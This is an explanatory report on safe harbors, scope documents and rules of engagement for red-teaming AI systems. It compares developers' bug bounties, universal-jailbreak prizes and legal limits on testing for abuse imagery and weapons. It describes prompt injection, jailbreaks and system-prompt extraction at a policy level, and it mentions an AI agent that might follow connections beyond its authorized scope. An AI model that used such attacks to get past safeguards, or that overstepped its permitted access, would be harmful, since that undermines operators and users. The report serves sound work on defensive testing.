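| Lawsuit by somebody else | The company will make the researcher's good faith known | The same, if the researcher asks and the company has the information |

The promise covers only research "reported to us", but even a careful researcher who sends the assistant 5,000 questions and finds nothing wrong may see nothing to report, and so could lose its protection. It would be prudent to send the company a short account of the negative result. The rule about who should benefit is a problem for a study of whether an image model produces fake nude pictures. Such a study mainly protects the people in the pictures, who may never have used the model, so the researcher would have to argue that it also makes the system itself safer.

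HackerOne's examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith include withholding findings until someone pays, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the AI system to build a competing product. Researchers who are unsure should ask the company before they start.

Neither statement mentions accounts, and the AI statement provides only a legal safe harbor. Waiving the terms of service removes the usual ground for suspending a tester's account, but a company that adopts the AI statement does not promise to keep the account open or restore it.

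### Who decides what good faith is

In its guide for companies, HackerOne advises against deciding unilaterally whether a researcher acted in good faith, because either side's first reaction may be mistaken. It says the two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. However, HackerOne names no arbitrator, and best practice is far less settled for testing AI behavior than for testing websites.

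The guide also rules out withdrawing protection retroactively. A researcher relies on the promise when running a test and cannot undo the test afterwards, so the promise would give no real protection if a company could withdraw it after a disagreement. The one exception is clear evidence of bad faith, in which case, HackerOne reasons, the protection never applied. A company that could decide alone what bad faith means could use this exception to escape the rule. HackerOne also objects to making protection depend on terms that the researcher accepts only when submitting a report, since that leaves the earlier testing in doubt.

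Both principles appear in the guide but not in the statement that researchers see on a company's page. The guide discusses them in terms of security research, and its legal disclaimer makes each company wholly responsible for its own program guidelines. A company can therefore adopt a HackerOne statement and keep rules that contradict the principles. HackerOne's records for a disclosure program that Anthropic (2026) closed in May mark it as protected by the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. Anthropic's policy for the program reserved "final and sole discretion" for the company over whether a researcher was acting in good faith.

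Adopting a statement doesn't change a program's scope either. The safe harbor covers how the company will treat people for testing the systems on its list, so if the hospital group adopted the AI statement but listed only its website, the assistant would remain out of scope. This restriction is reasonable because otherwise a setting on a web page could open systems that nobody had prepared for testing. A researcher who sees the safe harbor badge therefore still has to read the list.

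### What the developers promise

The table compares six large developers and gives the date of the evidence for each.

| Developer | Research covered | Legal waiver | Account protection | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security flaws; the main bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content | Yes, if Anthropic alone judges the effort to be in good faith | No promise in the policy | May 2026 |
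| OpenAI | Security flaws and some safety flaws; the public safety bounty excludes general jailbreaks | Yes, for security and academic safety research, as of 2024 | No known promise; an appeals process existed in 2024 | 2024 (waiver and appeals), March 2026 (coverage) |
| Google | Security flaws | Unclear | No known promise or appeals process | March 2024 |
| Microsoft | Vulnerabilities in its Copilot assistant | Yes, under a separate safe harbor policy for bounties | No known promise | December 2024 |
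| Meta | Security flaws | Yes, at Meta's sole discretion | No known promise or appeals process | March 2024 |
| xAI | Product security flaws; model safety reports go to a separate address | None in its published security rules | None in its published security rules | February 2026 |

In its bug bounty policy, Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but a researcher who jailbreaks Claude and reports it this way has no clear claim to the policy's legal waiver. The waiver protects efforts to find and disclose vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) likewise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". According to its list of voluntary commitments, Anthropic does run separate bounties for flaws in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

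HackerOne's record for the current Anthropic bounty leaves the fields for both of its safe harbor statements blank. This doesn't prove that Anthropic rejected the statements, but a researcher could hardly rely on a blank field. If Anthropic changes its policy, it guarantees that vulnerabilities already disclosed will remain under the policy in force when they were disclosed. It doesn't give the same assurance for testing that a researcher has finished but not yet reported.

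In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety flaws that would not qualify as security vulnerabilities, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reported that the new program follows the rules of the company's security bounty, with some additions. When the security bounty began, its rules included a safe harbor, but OpenAI would deny it to anyone who used extortion or threats, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). OpenAI handles some jailbreaks through private programs instead. For its biology program, it selects researchers from applications and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement.

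The entries for Google and Meta rest on the 2024 review by Longpre and colleagues, which is inconsistent about Google. Its text lists Google among the companies with safe harbors for security research, but its comparison of policies shows none for Google. Google announced a bounty for generative AI in October 2023 (Richardson and Hansen, 2023, *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*), but a bounty can exist without a legal promise. Microsoft's AI bounty is subject to a safe harbor policy that covers its bounties generally.

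xAI, the developer of the Grok models, tells researchers that they take part in its bounty at their own risk. Anyone with a claim against the company over the program can recover at most $200, which is less than xAI pays for all but the least serious flaws.

Stanford HAI found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That is still true of Anthropic, whose 2026 policy covers only part of the research and lets the company decide whether a tester acted in good faith. OpenAI now rewards some safety research, but its public program still excludes most jailbreaks. None of the six developers is known to both protect research on all kinds of flaws and make a promise about accounts. The evidence on Google, Meta and Microsoft is old enough that any of them may have changed its policy since.

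### What a company cannot promise

A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it. GitHub, for example, tells researchers that it cannot authorize research on anyone else's systems, and that it will not defend them or cover their costs if a third party takes action.

Suppose the hospital group adopts HackerOne's AI statement and puts the assistant in scope, and a researcher then jailbreaks it. The hospital has promised not to sue, but the developer of the underlying model has made no such promise and could treat the prompts as misuse. It is also unclear how much of the assistant the statement covers, because HackerOne limits the promise to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and the hospital does not control the underlying model. To be protected from both the hospital and the developer, the researcher would need a safe harbor from each.

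Reporting a flaw can create a further risk if the company passes the report on. Before GitHub shares the substance of a report with an affected company, it notifies the researcher and gets that company's written commitment not to sue or go to the police. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission. However, GitHub warns that a court could order it to hand over information despite its objections.

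A company's safe harbor also can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The company can decline to report a researcher, and its public authorization would make a charge of unauthorized access harder to prove. Longpre and colleagues accept that their proposal covers civil but not criminal liability. Where the output of a test is itself illegal, they want governments to protect the testing, if appropriate, by statute or by a policy of not prosecuting.

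People whose data a test exposes have not agreed to the safe harbor. If a hospital's AI assistant shows a researcher a stranger's appointments, the hospital can waive its own claims but not the patient's. HackerOne suggests that a safe harbor may help a company in this situation, because some privacy laws treat authorized access differently from a reportable data breach. The hospital might then not have to send a formal notification, but this would not help the patient, who might want to know about the exposure. The researcher's best protection is to stop testing and delete the data, as Longpre and colleagues propose, or to use invented patients from the start.

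### The objection that safe harbors shelter misuse

Developers have reason to fear that a safe harbor would also protect people who want to do harm. Someone caught asking a model how to make a weapon could claim to be testing the model, and the developer would find that hard to disprove from the requests alone.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct that a malicious user is unlikely to show. Such a user will not have reported the flaw or kept the details confidential, and so would fail the test when the company or a court investigated. The law against the underlying harm would still apply, and the company would still have to prevent misuse. Longpre and colleagues also argue that the present bans discourage honest researchers from studying the same flaws that criminals exploit.

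A company loses little by promising not to sue honest researchers, because it can examine the facts before deciding whether someone qualifies. Promising not to suspend their accounts is riskier, because suspension is meant to stop ongoing activity. If a model has already given someone useful instructions for making a pathogen, a later finding of bad faith cannot undo that. Longpre and colleagues concede that the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor is distinguishing researchers from malicious users without notable costs to developers.

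The difficulty varies with the kind of test. A researcher who asks an assistant thousands of questions about chest pain learns nothing dangerous, so a company could leave the account open and ask the researcher about it later. Testing whether an assistant will help with biological weapons justifies approval in advance, which OpenAI already requires for its biology bounty. Longpre and colleagues would have an independent body choose the researchers, whereas OpenAI chooses them itself.

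Brundage and colleagues also recommend making safe harbors "targeted", so that they protect only people who follow established best practices and don't leave a liability gap, in which a tester causes harm and nobody is held responsible. An auditing firm with standard procedures could meet the best-practices requirement more easily than a lone researcher, for whom few established practices yet exist.

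## Writing the scope of a red-team exercise or bug bounty

A safe harbor or testing contract covers only what the company has put in scope. If the scope is too broad, testers may access systems that nobody had the authority to offer them, or produce results that nobody can interpret. Testers working within too narrow a scope may miss flaws that a real attacker, who isn't bound by it, would find.

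### Purpose, model and connected tools

The first entry should name the decision that the evidence will inform. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends settling what the evidence is for before anyone plans an attack, and naming the person who will act on it. The hospital group might want to know whether to open its assistant to every patient in March. Testers who know this will spend little time on rude answers and a lot on answers that could keep someone with chest pain at home. A broad purpose, such as "find weaknesses", lets testers look for unexpected problems, but the hospital could end up with fifty unrelated failures and no better idea of whether to launch. Testers with a narrow purpose can miss a serious flaw that nobody had thought of, so it is worth reserving some time for open exploration.

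Sinha and colleagues also recommend that the organization describe the attackers it is worried about. A curious patient with an ordinary account can do less than a thief with a nurse's password, so a hospital would learn little about what the thief could do from a test that imitates the patient.

Developers update their models often, so a scope that covers "the assistant" may cover two different systems by the end of a two-week test. A strict scope fixes the model version, hidden instructions, filters and settings, and allows no updates until the test ends. This makes the results easier for other people to reproduce, but both the results and the permission go out of date with the next update. When OpenAI (2026) extended its bounty for biology jailbreaks to GPT-5.6, it announced that testing of GPT-5.5 would end on July 27. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* has a looser scope that follows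 updates and requires flaws to work on the latest version. Microsoft therefore avoids paying for flaws it has already fixed, but a researcher can lose a reward if Microsoft releases an update before it receives the report.

Testers can't damage anyone's records through an assistant with its tools switched off, but they also can't find out whether it would show one patient's appointments to another. If the tools stay on, the scope should list each one, which copy of it testers may access, and whether they may change data there. OpenAI's safety bounty covers the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, but requires such tests to comply with the terms of any third parties. This leaves the scope loose, because each researcher has to find and interpret those terms. For a bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, Microsoft instead named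 11 places where people use the product, from Word to the mobile apps. Researchers knew exactly where to look, but the bounty left everything else to other programs.

### Flaws, methods and the definition of success

Microsoft's classification of AI vulnerabilities lists narrowly defined flaws. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Microsoft rates this as critical if it lets the attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything, and as important if the user has to click on something. Getting the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions does not count as a vulnerability. Researchers can therefore predict how Microsoft will treat most findings, but a new kind of flaw may fit none of the classes, in which case Microsoft decides at its discretion.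 A loose description such as "any harmful behavior" leaves nothing out but is likely to cause arguments over whether each finding qualifies.

The scope can list either the methods testers may use or the methods they may not. Within the authorized scope, Microsoft's rules for security tests on its Azure cloud list prohibited activities rather than permitted techniques. This gives testers more freedom to try new methods, but it also permits anything harmful that the drafters forgot to ban. With a list of permitted methods, a tester who has a new idea must stop and ask.

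A scope document can make a risky method acceptable by setting a numerical limit on its use. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, which the security firm Praetorian publishes for its clients, permits testers to try common passwords on many accounts, but no more than once per account per hour. A higher limit could lock employees out of their accounts, while a lower one would slow the test.

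Testers also need to agree on what counts as a successful attack before they see results. The loosest standard accepts a screenshot of one bad answer. For an attack that hijacks a user's agent, OpenAI requires the behavior to be reproducible at least half the time. This spares its staff from investigating flukes but excludes some serious flaws. An attack that worked one time in ten would not qualify, but a criminal who sent it to 1,000 patients' assistants would succeed about 100 times.

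When success depends on human judgment, as it does with medical advice, *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends specifying how to train the judges, what criteria they use and how they settle disagreements. The judges may also need a baseline to compare the model's answers with. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information anyone could easily find with a search engine, and Microsoft considers content about chemical, biological or nuclear harm only if it goes beyond what is readily available to the public. That makes sense for weapons, because the concern is how much the model adds to an attacker's knowledge. It would be a mistake for the hospital, because advice to ignore chest pain is just as dangerous when it is common on the internet.

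### Dates and caps

Microsoft ran its bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and only participants in a live hacking event could enter. A short window makes it easier to have staff ready and to tell tests from attacks. But flaws can appear after the window closes, and attackers will keep looking for them. An open-ended program can catch those flaws, but the company must be ready for tests at any time.

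A cap on queries limits the cost and disruption of a test, but also what the testers can conclude. Suppose an assistant gives an unsafe answer to a question with probability *p*, independently on each attempt. The chance of seeing no unsafe answers in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After 20 clean attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because (1 − 0.14)<sup>20</sup> is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 clean attempts. A hospital that allows very few prompts will therefore learn little from a good result.

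Without a numeric traffic limit, testers have to guess how much the company will tolerate. Anthropic tells researchers not to use tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", which could mean a hundred requests a minute or a hundred thousand. Legitimate testing can produce a lot of traffic. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants in a public challenge to break Claude's safeguards had more than 300,000 chat interactions, or roughly 900 each.

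Spending needs a separate cap, particularly for agents. One prompt may lead an agent to call the model and its tools dozens of times, so a limit on prompts does not limit the bill. If the cap is too low, however, the test may end halfway through a promising attack.

### Contacts, logs and signatures

The contact entry should name someone who can answer questions and someone who can stop the test, who may be the same person. A shared mailbox may go unread if the test goes wrong at night, and a single named manager may be on holiday, so each contact needs a deputy. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, its general bounty terms, restrict discussion of an unpublished case to the company's researcher portal. This keeps sensitive details in one place, but a researcher who disagrees with a decision can request only one further review and must do so within 30 days.

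Good logs let testers prove that they stayed in scope, and let defenders recognize them. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to sign up with a HackerOne email address and to attach their username to every request. Microsoft asks researchers to put "MSOBB" in the name of their test account where possible, and to include the conversation ID in their report. Without such markers, a company's staff may waste hours on a false alarm. The drawback is that defenders who know who is testing them may not respond as they would to a stranger.

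A full log of prompts and replies contains any dangerous or private material the test produced. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* suggests keeping the sensitive parts in a restricted annex so that the summary can be public while access to the evidence stays limited.

The NIST manual's minimum of two signatures, from the test leader and senior management, is enough when the organization owns everything in scope. Each additional owner who has to sign can delay the start by weeks, but leaving one out may get the testers arrested, as happened to the two men in the Iowa courthouse.

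### A scope document for the hospital

The hospital group and its security firm might settle on the following terms.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to open the assistant to all patients on March 1, 2027; the chief medical officer makes the decision |
| Model and configuration | A test deployment with the model version, hidden instructions and filters planned for launch; no updates during the test |
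| Connected tools | One test copy of the appointments system, containing 200 invented patient records; all other tools off |
| Flaws | Unsafe advice about ten listed emergencies; reading or changing another patient's record |
| Methods | Messages from test accounts; instructions hidden in the invented records; software that sends prompts the testers have approved |
| Success criterion | For advice, two clinicians independently judge that the reply would delay emergency care, and a third settles disagreements; for records, one field from another patient's record is enough |
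| Dates | January 25 to February 5, 2027 (10 working days), 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
| Testers and caps | 3 named testers, 6,000 prompts and $3,000 in charges; the test ends when either cap runs out |
| Contacts | The assistant's manager and a deputy, either of whom can stop the test; the security desks of the developer, the cloud host and the appointments company |
| Logs | Every prompt, reply and tool call, with the time and the tester's name; the firm deletes its copy after 90 days |
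| Signatures | The firm's test leader and the hospital's chief executive; the developer, cloud host and appointments company, each for its own systems |

The caps allow each tester 200 prompts a day. The firm could use 4,000 of the 6,000 prompts to test medical advice by writing 20 versions of a question about each emergency and sending each version 20 times. If all 400 replies about strokes were safe, the average failure rate across those 20 versions would probably be below 1 percent. One of the versions could still fail much more often, since it was sent only 20 times. The other 2,000 prompts would go to attempts to read or change records.

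Suppose that, to save time, someone replaces the entry for connected tools with "all connected systems". The number of testers, days and prompts stays the same, but the testers' permission becomes much broader.

| System | One named test copy | "All connected systems" |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy with 200 invented records | In scope | In scope |
| Live appointments system | Out of scope | Apparently in scope if the assistant or the test copy has a link to it |
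| Independent clinics' patient records | Out of scope | Apparently in scope through the live system, although the clinics never agreed |
| Cloud host's other services | Out of scope | Open to argument, since the assistant runs on the host's computers |
| A text-messaging tool that an engineer connects in the second week | Out of scope | In scope as soon as the engineer connects it, even if it can reach real patients |

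A tester who opened a clinic's records could point to a signed document that seemed to allow it, though the hospital had no power to grant that access. A cautious tester might read the same line narrowly and leave the live system alone, and the hospital would wrongly believe that someone had tested it. An AI agent working for the testers might follow every connection it found. Anthropic ran evaluations in which the prompt didn't limit where the model could search, and a later section describes what happened.

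The longer wording takes little extra effort. It names the one system in scope, its owner and its network address, and puts everything else off limits until the contact agrees in writing.

### Standing permission for an internal red team

The hospital's document expires on February 5. A company with its own red team can instead issue a standing mandate, which authorizes the team's work until someone changes or withdraws it. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, has published one called *Red Team Rules of Engagement*. All systems that GitLab manages are in scope, and the team needs no prior approval for any activity that follows the rules. Employees can request an exemption for a system.

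Some work needs more permission than the general mandate provides. Outside systems that GitLab uses for its business are in scope, but the red team often needs their owners' consent. A company laptop is in scope only if the employee who uses it has opted in. If the employee opts out after the team has broken into the laptop, the team deletes any data it took.

GitLab's red team must get approval for stealth operations, which it does not announce widely, from at least one level of leadership in the incident response group, the senior manager of threat management, and all the "trusted participants" who will know about the operation. The team also writes detailed rules for each operation. GitLab therefore still requires approval for each test where surprise makes an accident or a misunderstanding more likely.

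The rules also let senior security staff ask, in a private chat channel, whether a suspicious event is a test. The red team pauses any stealth activity until it can give a definite answer. If the event was a test, the operation may continue in secret, continue in the open or stop, according to a plan written beforehand. In Iowa, the sheriff and the client had no such arrangement.

GitLab's team may use one compromised system to reach others in the company's cloud. Microsoft, by contrast, requires outside researchers who find a flaw in its online services to report it immediately and do nothing beyond an initial proof. GitLab's broader permission makes its tests more realistic. The company can allow it because it employs the testers, keeps detailed records of their work and can audit them as it would a real intruder.

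A standing mandate lets a team test a new system on the day it appears, but nobody has to consider first whether the system is ready for an attack. That check is useful for an agent that can send email or spend money. GitLab's rules describe attacks on ordinary computer systems and don't cap prompts or charges. A single-test document requires someone to look at each target, but writing one for every small test would take time away from testing.

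The hospital group could reasonably give its own security staff standing permission to test its app. That permission could not cover the appointments company's software, so a test of both would still need a document like the one above.

### Four developers' bounties

A bounty is also a standing mandate, but it is for strangers, who have only the published rules to go by.

Google's current AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. SecurityWeek describes these as content-related, so an injection that stole a user's data might still qualify as a security flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that a single panel reviews each submission and pays the highest amount available under either the security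 or the abuse rules. Only SQ Magazine, a minor trade site, reports a disclosure period, which it gives as 90 days.

The table compares Google's rules with those of three other developers.

| Terms | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws paid for | Security flaws in infrastructure and code | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls; other security flaws under a separate bounty | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Security flaws of at least moderate severity |
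| Breaking the model's content rules | Excluded from the public bounty; some private programs pay | Mostly excluded from the public bounty; some private programs pay | Excluded; researchers use the feedback tool in the product | Excluded; researchers can report it without a bounty |
| Who may enter | People with a HackerOne address who are not under US sanctions | Applicants; OpenAI selects entrants to its biology program | The public | People aged 14 or over, except recent staff and residents of sanctioned countries |
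| Rewards | $100 for a report that only changes documentation; up to $25,000 in a private jailbreak program | $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak; no amounts in the announcement of the public safety bounty | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | $100 to $30,000 |
| Confidentiality | Until Anthropic confirms in writing that disclosure may go ahead | Nondisclosure agreement for the biology program | 90 days, according to SQ Magazine | Until Microsoft fixes the flaw, and 30 more days for details that would help attackers |

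A bug bounty's top reward can be much higher than its rewards for AI flaws. Microsoft pays $30,000 only for critical flaws of two conventional kinds, such as one that lets an attacker run code. It pays at most $8,000 for manipulating the model's responses, the category that includes prompt injection. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the usual amount.

The confidentiality terms differ most in who controls the timing of disclosure. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to keep even the existence of a flaw secret until it gives written confirmation. Its policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although it refers researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines on disclosure. Microsoft withdraws the bounty from anyone who imposes a deadline for the repair. Someone who publishes too early may have to return the money. A fixed period such as 90 days gives researchers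 more leverage, but it could expose users if the repair takes longer.

Both companies also have rules about reports produced by AI. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close false reports written by AI or automated scanners. Microsoft can suspend people who submit many reports that no human has checked. These rules save the companies time but make more work for honest researchers who use AI to search for flaws.

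### Paying for one attack that works on every question

The private programs that pay for jailbreaks often require more than one harmful answer. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), an entrant had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000, later raised to $50,000, to the first person to find one, and could give smaller awards for partial success. In an earlier round on GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) used ten questions and offered $10,000 to the first team to get the model to answer them all with several prompts.

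In a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, Anthropic explains why a jailbreak's breadth matters. An attacker can reuse a broad technique against many targets, and if causing harm takes several steps, a broad technique is more likely to work on all of them. The same reasoning applies to biology, where one answer may be useless without the next.

A fixed set of questions also lets the developer compare entrants and tell when someone has won. The developer can choose which dangerous subjects testers ask about, which it could not do if it paid for any alarming answer. The nondisclosure agreement for OpenAI's program covers the prompts, the model's replies and the findings, so entrants can't publish unsuccessful attempts either.

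Even so, a rule like this can be hard to apply. Anthropic's public challenge had eight levels, each with its own question. It offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass them all with one jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to pass them all using different jailbreaks. The two prizes totaled $30,000, but HackerOne reports that Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams. One had a universal jailbreak, two had used several jailbreaks, and the fourth had one that HackerOne calls "borderline-universal". Anthropic evidently valued some results that did not fit the announced prizes.

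The main drawback of paying only for universal attacks is that researchers have little reason to report narrow ones. Anthropic's draft scale accounts for this by permitting a higher rating for a narrow or unreliable technique if a single output is severe enough. A bounty could do the same with a separate prize for such attacks. Discretionary awards for partial success help somewhat, but researchers can't know beforehand what they will get for weeks of work.

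Anthropic now also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model through a separate HackerOne program. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes Anthropic's older private bounty, which focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these programs would pay for a report that a model gave dangerous advice about chest pain.

### Why reports of harmful output go elsewhere

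Google wants harmful answers reported through the feedback tool in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the tool records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior. The fix is usually to train the whole model further over a longer period, so a bounty team may have no single repair to confirm.

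This is a good reason for an ordinary user to report one bad answer through the feedback tool, but it is less convincing for a researcher who has sent thousands of prompts and recorded the version and settings each time. The tool may capture each conversation, but the researcher's main finding is how often the model fails across all of them. Google could ask for the same technical details on a bounty form. Its argument about repairs is stronger because a bounty normally pays for a specific flaw that the company can fix and then check.

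OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher might qualify by finding that one faulty instruction made an assistant dismiss chest pain, but probably not by finding that the model was somewhat too reassuring about all symptoms, even though the second problem could hurt more people.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often fall outside the threat models security teams are used to, which makes them harder to classify and report. Microsoft's rules reflect this difficulty. Microsoft accepts reports of biased, violent or otherwise harmful content through its researcher portal, but decides only whether to investigate them. It considers how detailed the response was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how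 the user had interacted with the model. It doesn't rate the severity of these reports, and since its bounty payments depend on severity, there is no obvious way to set a payment for them.

Paying for every harmful output would also be expensive, because one jailbreak can produce thousands of them. A developer could instead pay for a measured failure rate on an agreed set of questions, much as the biology programs pay for a complete set of answers. The developer would have to decide which ordinary harms are worth measuring, and accept reports of failures it may not know how to fix. Until a developer offers such a program, a hospital will probably have to hire its own testers to look for bad medical advice.

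## What testers may not touch

Rules of engagement usually put some things off limits even when testing them would be useful. Testers can work around most bans on using customer data and live services. For example, a made-up patient record can reveal the same flaw as a real one. Harmless substitutes are much harder to find for images that are illegal to make or for classified information.

### Data, live services and copies of the model

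| Off limits | Reason | What testers use instead | What the substitute can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's accounts and data | Those people never agreed to the test, and privacy law may apply | Two accounts of the tester's own, with invented records | Errors that only real, untidy records cause |
| Live services | A crash or a flood of prompts affects real users | A separate copy with a traffic limit | Differences between the copy and the live service |
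| Systems that third parties own | The client cannot authorize an attack on them | A simulated tool that returns invented answers | Flaws in the third party's software |
| Model weights, training data and bulk outputs | A thief or competitor could use them to copy the model | A decoy file, planted text, a capped number of outputs | Leaks that appear only at large scale |

A tester can check whether the hospital's assistant leaks appointments by creating two invented patients, signing in as the first and trying to read the second's record. If that works, it would probably work on a real patient too. If a real name turns up, the tester stops at once, because reading on would only expose more people.

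Tests of AI products can also affect strangers without crashing anything. If someone tests prompt injection on a public web page, another person's assistant may follow the hidden instructions. Testers should use a page that only their own account can open, and make sure any email the agent sends goes to an address they control. The hospital's firm could likewise replace a text-messaging tool with a program that accepts messages but doesn't deliver them.

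The ban on copying a model is harder to reconcile with ordinary testing. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters. A competitor who can't get the weights can still collect many of the model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them. A tester measuring a failure rate also collects thousands of answers, so the two may look alike to the developer. The rules should state how many answers the tester may keep and for how long, and should forbid anyone from training a competing model on them.

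An internal team can test the protection around the weights by trying to remove a decoy file stored in the same place. For training data, the developer can plant invented passages before training and ask testers to recover them. Outside testers who could not plant passages must rely on a few short extracts of real training data, which may contain somebody's personal details.

### Images that are illegal to make

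A developer's permission is no protection when the output is itself illegal, as sexual abuse imagery of children is.

United States law gives testers almost no protection if they generate child sexual abuse images. It is a federal crime to knowingly produce or possess these images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from a photograph of a real child, and the law has no general exception for testing. Someone charged with possession has a defense if they had fewer than three images, let nobody but the police see them, and promptly destroyed or reported them. That defense may help someone who comes across an image by accident, but it is a poor fit for a tester who set out to make the model produce one, and it doesn't apply to a charge of production. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research doesn't help either, because it concerns computer crime.

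Developers therefore test indirectly. They can send written requests to the filter with the image generator disconnected, which shows whether the filter would block the requests but not what the model would produce if the filter failed. They can also search the training data for known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints. For intimate images of adults, a tester may be able to use pictures of a colleague who has agreed, because the offense generally depends on a lack of consent. Developers need legal advice before doing any of this, because in some places the request can be an offense even if the model refuses it.

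Britain decided to change its law on testing AI systems for child abuse material. On November 12, 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity licensed to search for child abuse content, welcomed the change because a tester who inadvertently created a criminal image could be committing an offense (IWF, 2025). The bill before Parliament already contained a power to authorize tests for child abuse material, and the government's amendments widened it to cover advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers, according to the UK Government's *New law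 to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

As far as is known, the defense is not yet available. The relevant sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on June 29, 2026, two months after it passed. But section 111 provides only that a minister "may by regulations provide defences" for people the minister has authorized. Both houses of Parliament must approve those regulations in draft, and there is no sign that any had been made by early December. A developer that relied on the announcement and started testing would face the same legal risk as before.

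The Act also makes it an offense to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimized to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defenses, according to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Other organizations that want to examine such a model will have to rely on the regulations.

Under the scheme described in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, a minister could attach conditions to an authorization, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover the cost. The regulations could also make breaching the safety conditions a crime punishable by a fine, because an authorized tester might ignore them. Parliament would vote on the regulations but not on who gets permission, a decision the Home Office regards as "essentially a contractual or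 regulatory process".

This is nearly the opposite of the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, which would protect researchers based on how they behave, not who they are. The British scheme would probably not protect an unaffiliated researcher. The stricter approach seems right for this material, because a review afterwards would come too late for a real child whose likeness the images used.

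### Classified nuclear information

Only someone who knows the right answer can tell whether a model has correctly explained how to build a nuclear weapon. In the United States, most people who know are government employees or contractors with security clearances. They are not allowed to tell a developer's staff which answers were right, because even marking an answer "correct" could confirm a secret. The Atomic Energy Act also restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. An accurate answer might therefore be restricted as soon as a model produced it, although the courts have not settled that point.

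For these reasons the government does the testing itself, then gives the developer information that uncleared staff can use. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024 and later gave the company a list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In August 2025 the company announced that the classifier had been 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests.

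That is an achievement, because the people who did it were never allowed to see the secrets they were protecting. It is difficult for outsiders to check, though, because they can't see what the agency left off the list. Accuracy on test prompts also may not carry over to someone trying to avoid detection. A developer without a government partner would have no such list.

The same division of labor suits other classified subjects, such as military plans or intelligence methods. The agency that owns the secret runs the test on its own computers and reports a level of risk, and the developer never sees the dangerous answers.

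### Biological and chemical weapons

Much of the knowledge needed for a biological or chemical weapon is not classified, so a company can hire people who understand it. But if a model wrote complete and correct instructions during a test, the transcript would be as dangerous as the model and easier to steal.

Testers reduce this danger with proxy questions, which call for similar knowledge or skill but have answers that are safe to write down. They might ask why a routine experiment on a harmless virus failed instead of how to grow a dangerous one. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent, which showed, without any request for a weapon, that it could give useful advice in a laboratory.

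For questions that have no safe proxy, developers use vetted graders. The developer checks the expertise and background of a few specialists, who read the model's answers on a controlled computer and score them against written criteria. The published report can give the scores and leave out the answers. A developer can also divide the work so that no grader sees every step of a process. But a small group is hard for others to check, particularly if the developer chose its members and they have all signed nondisclosure agreements.

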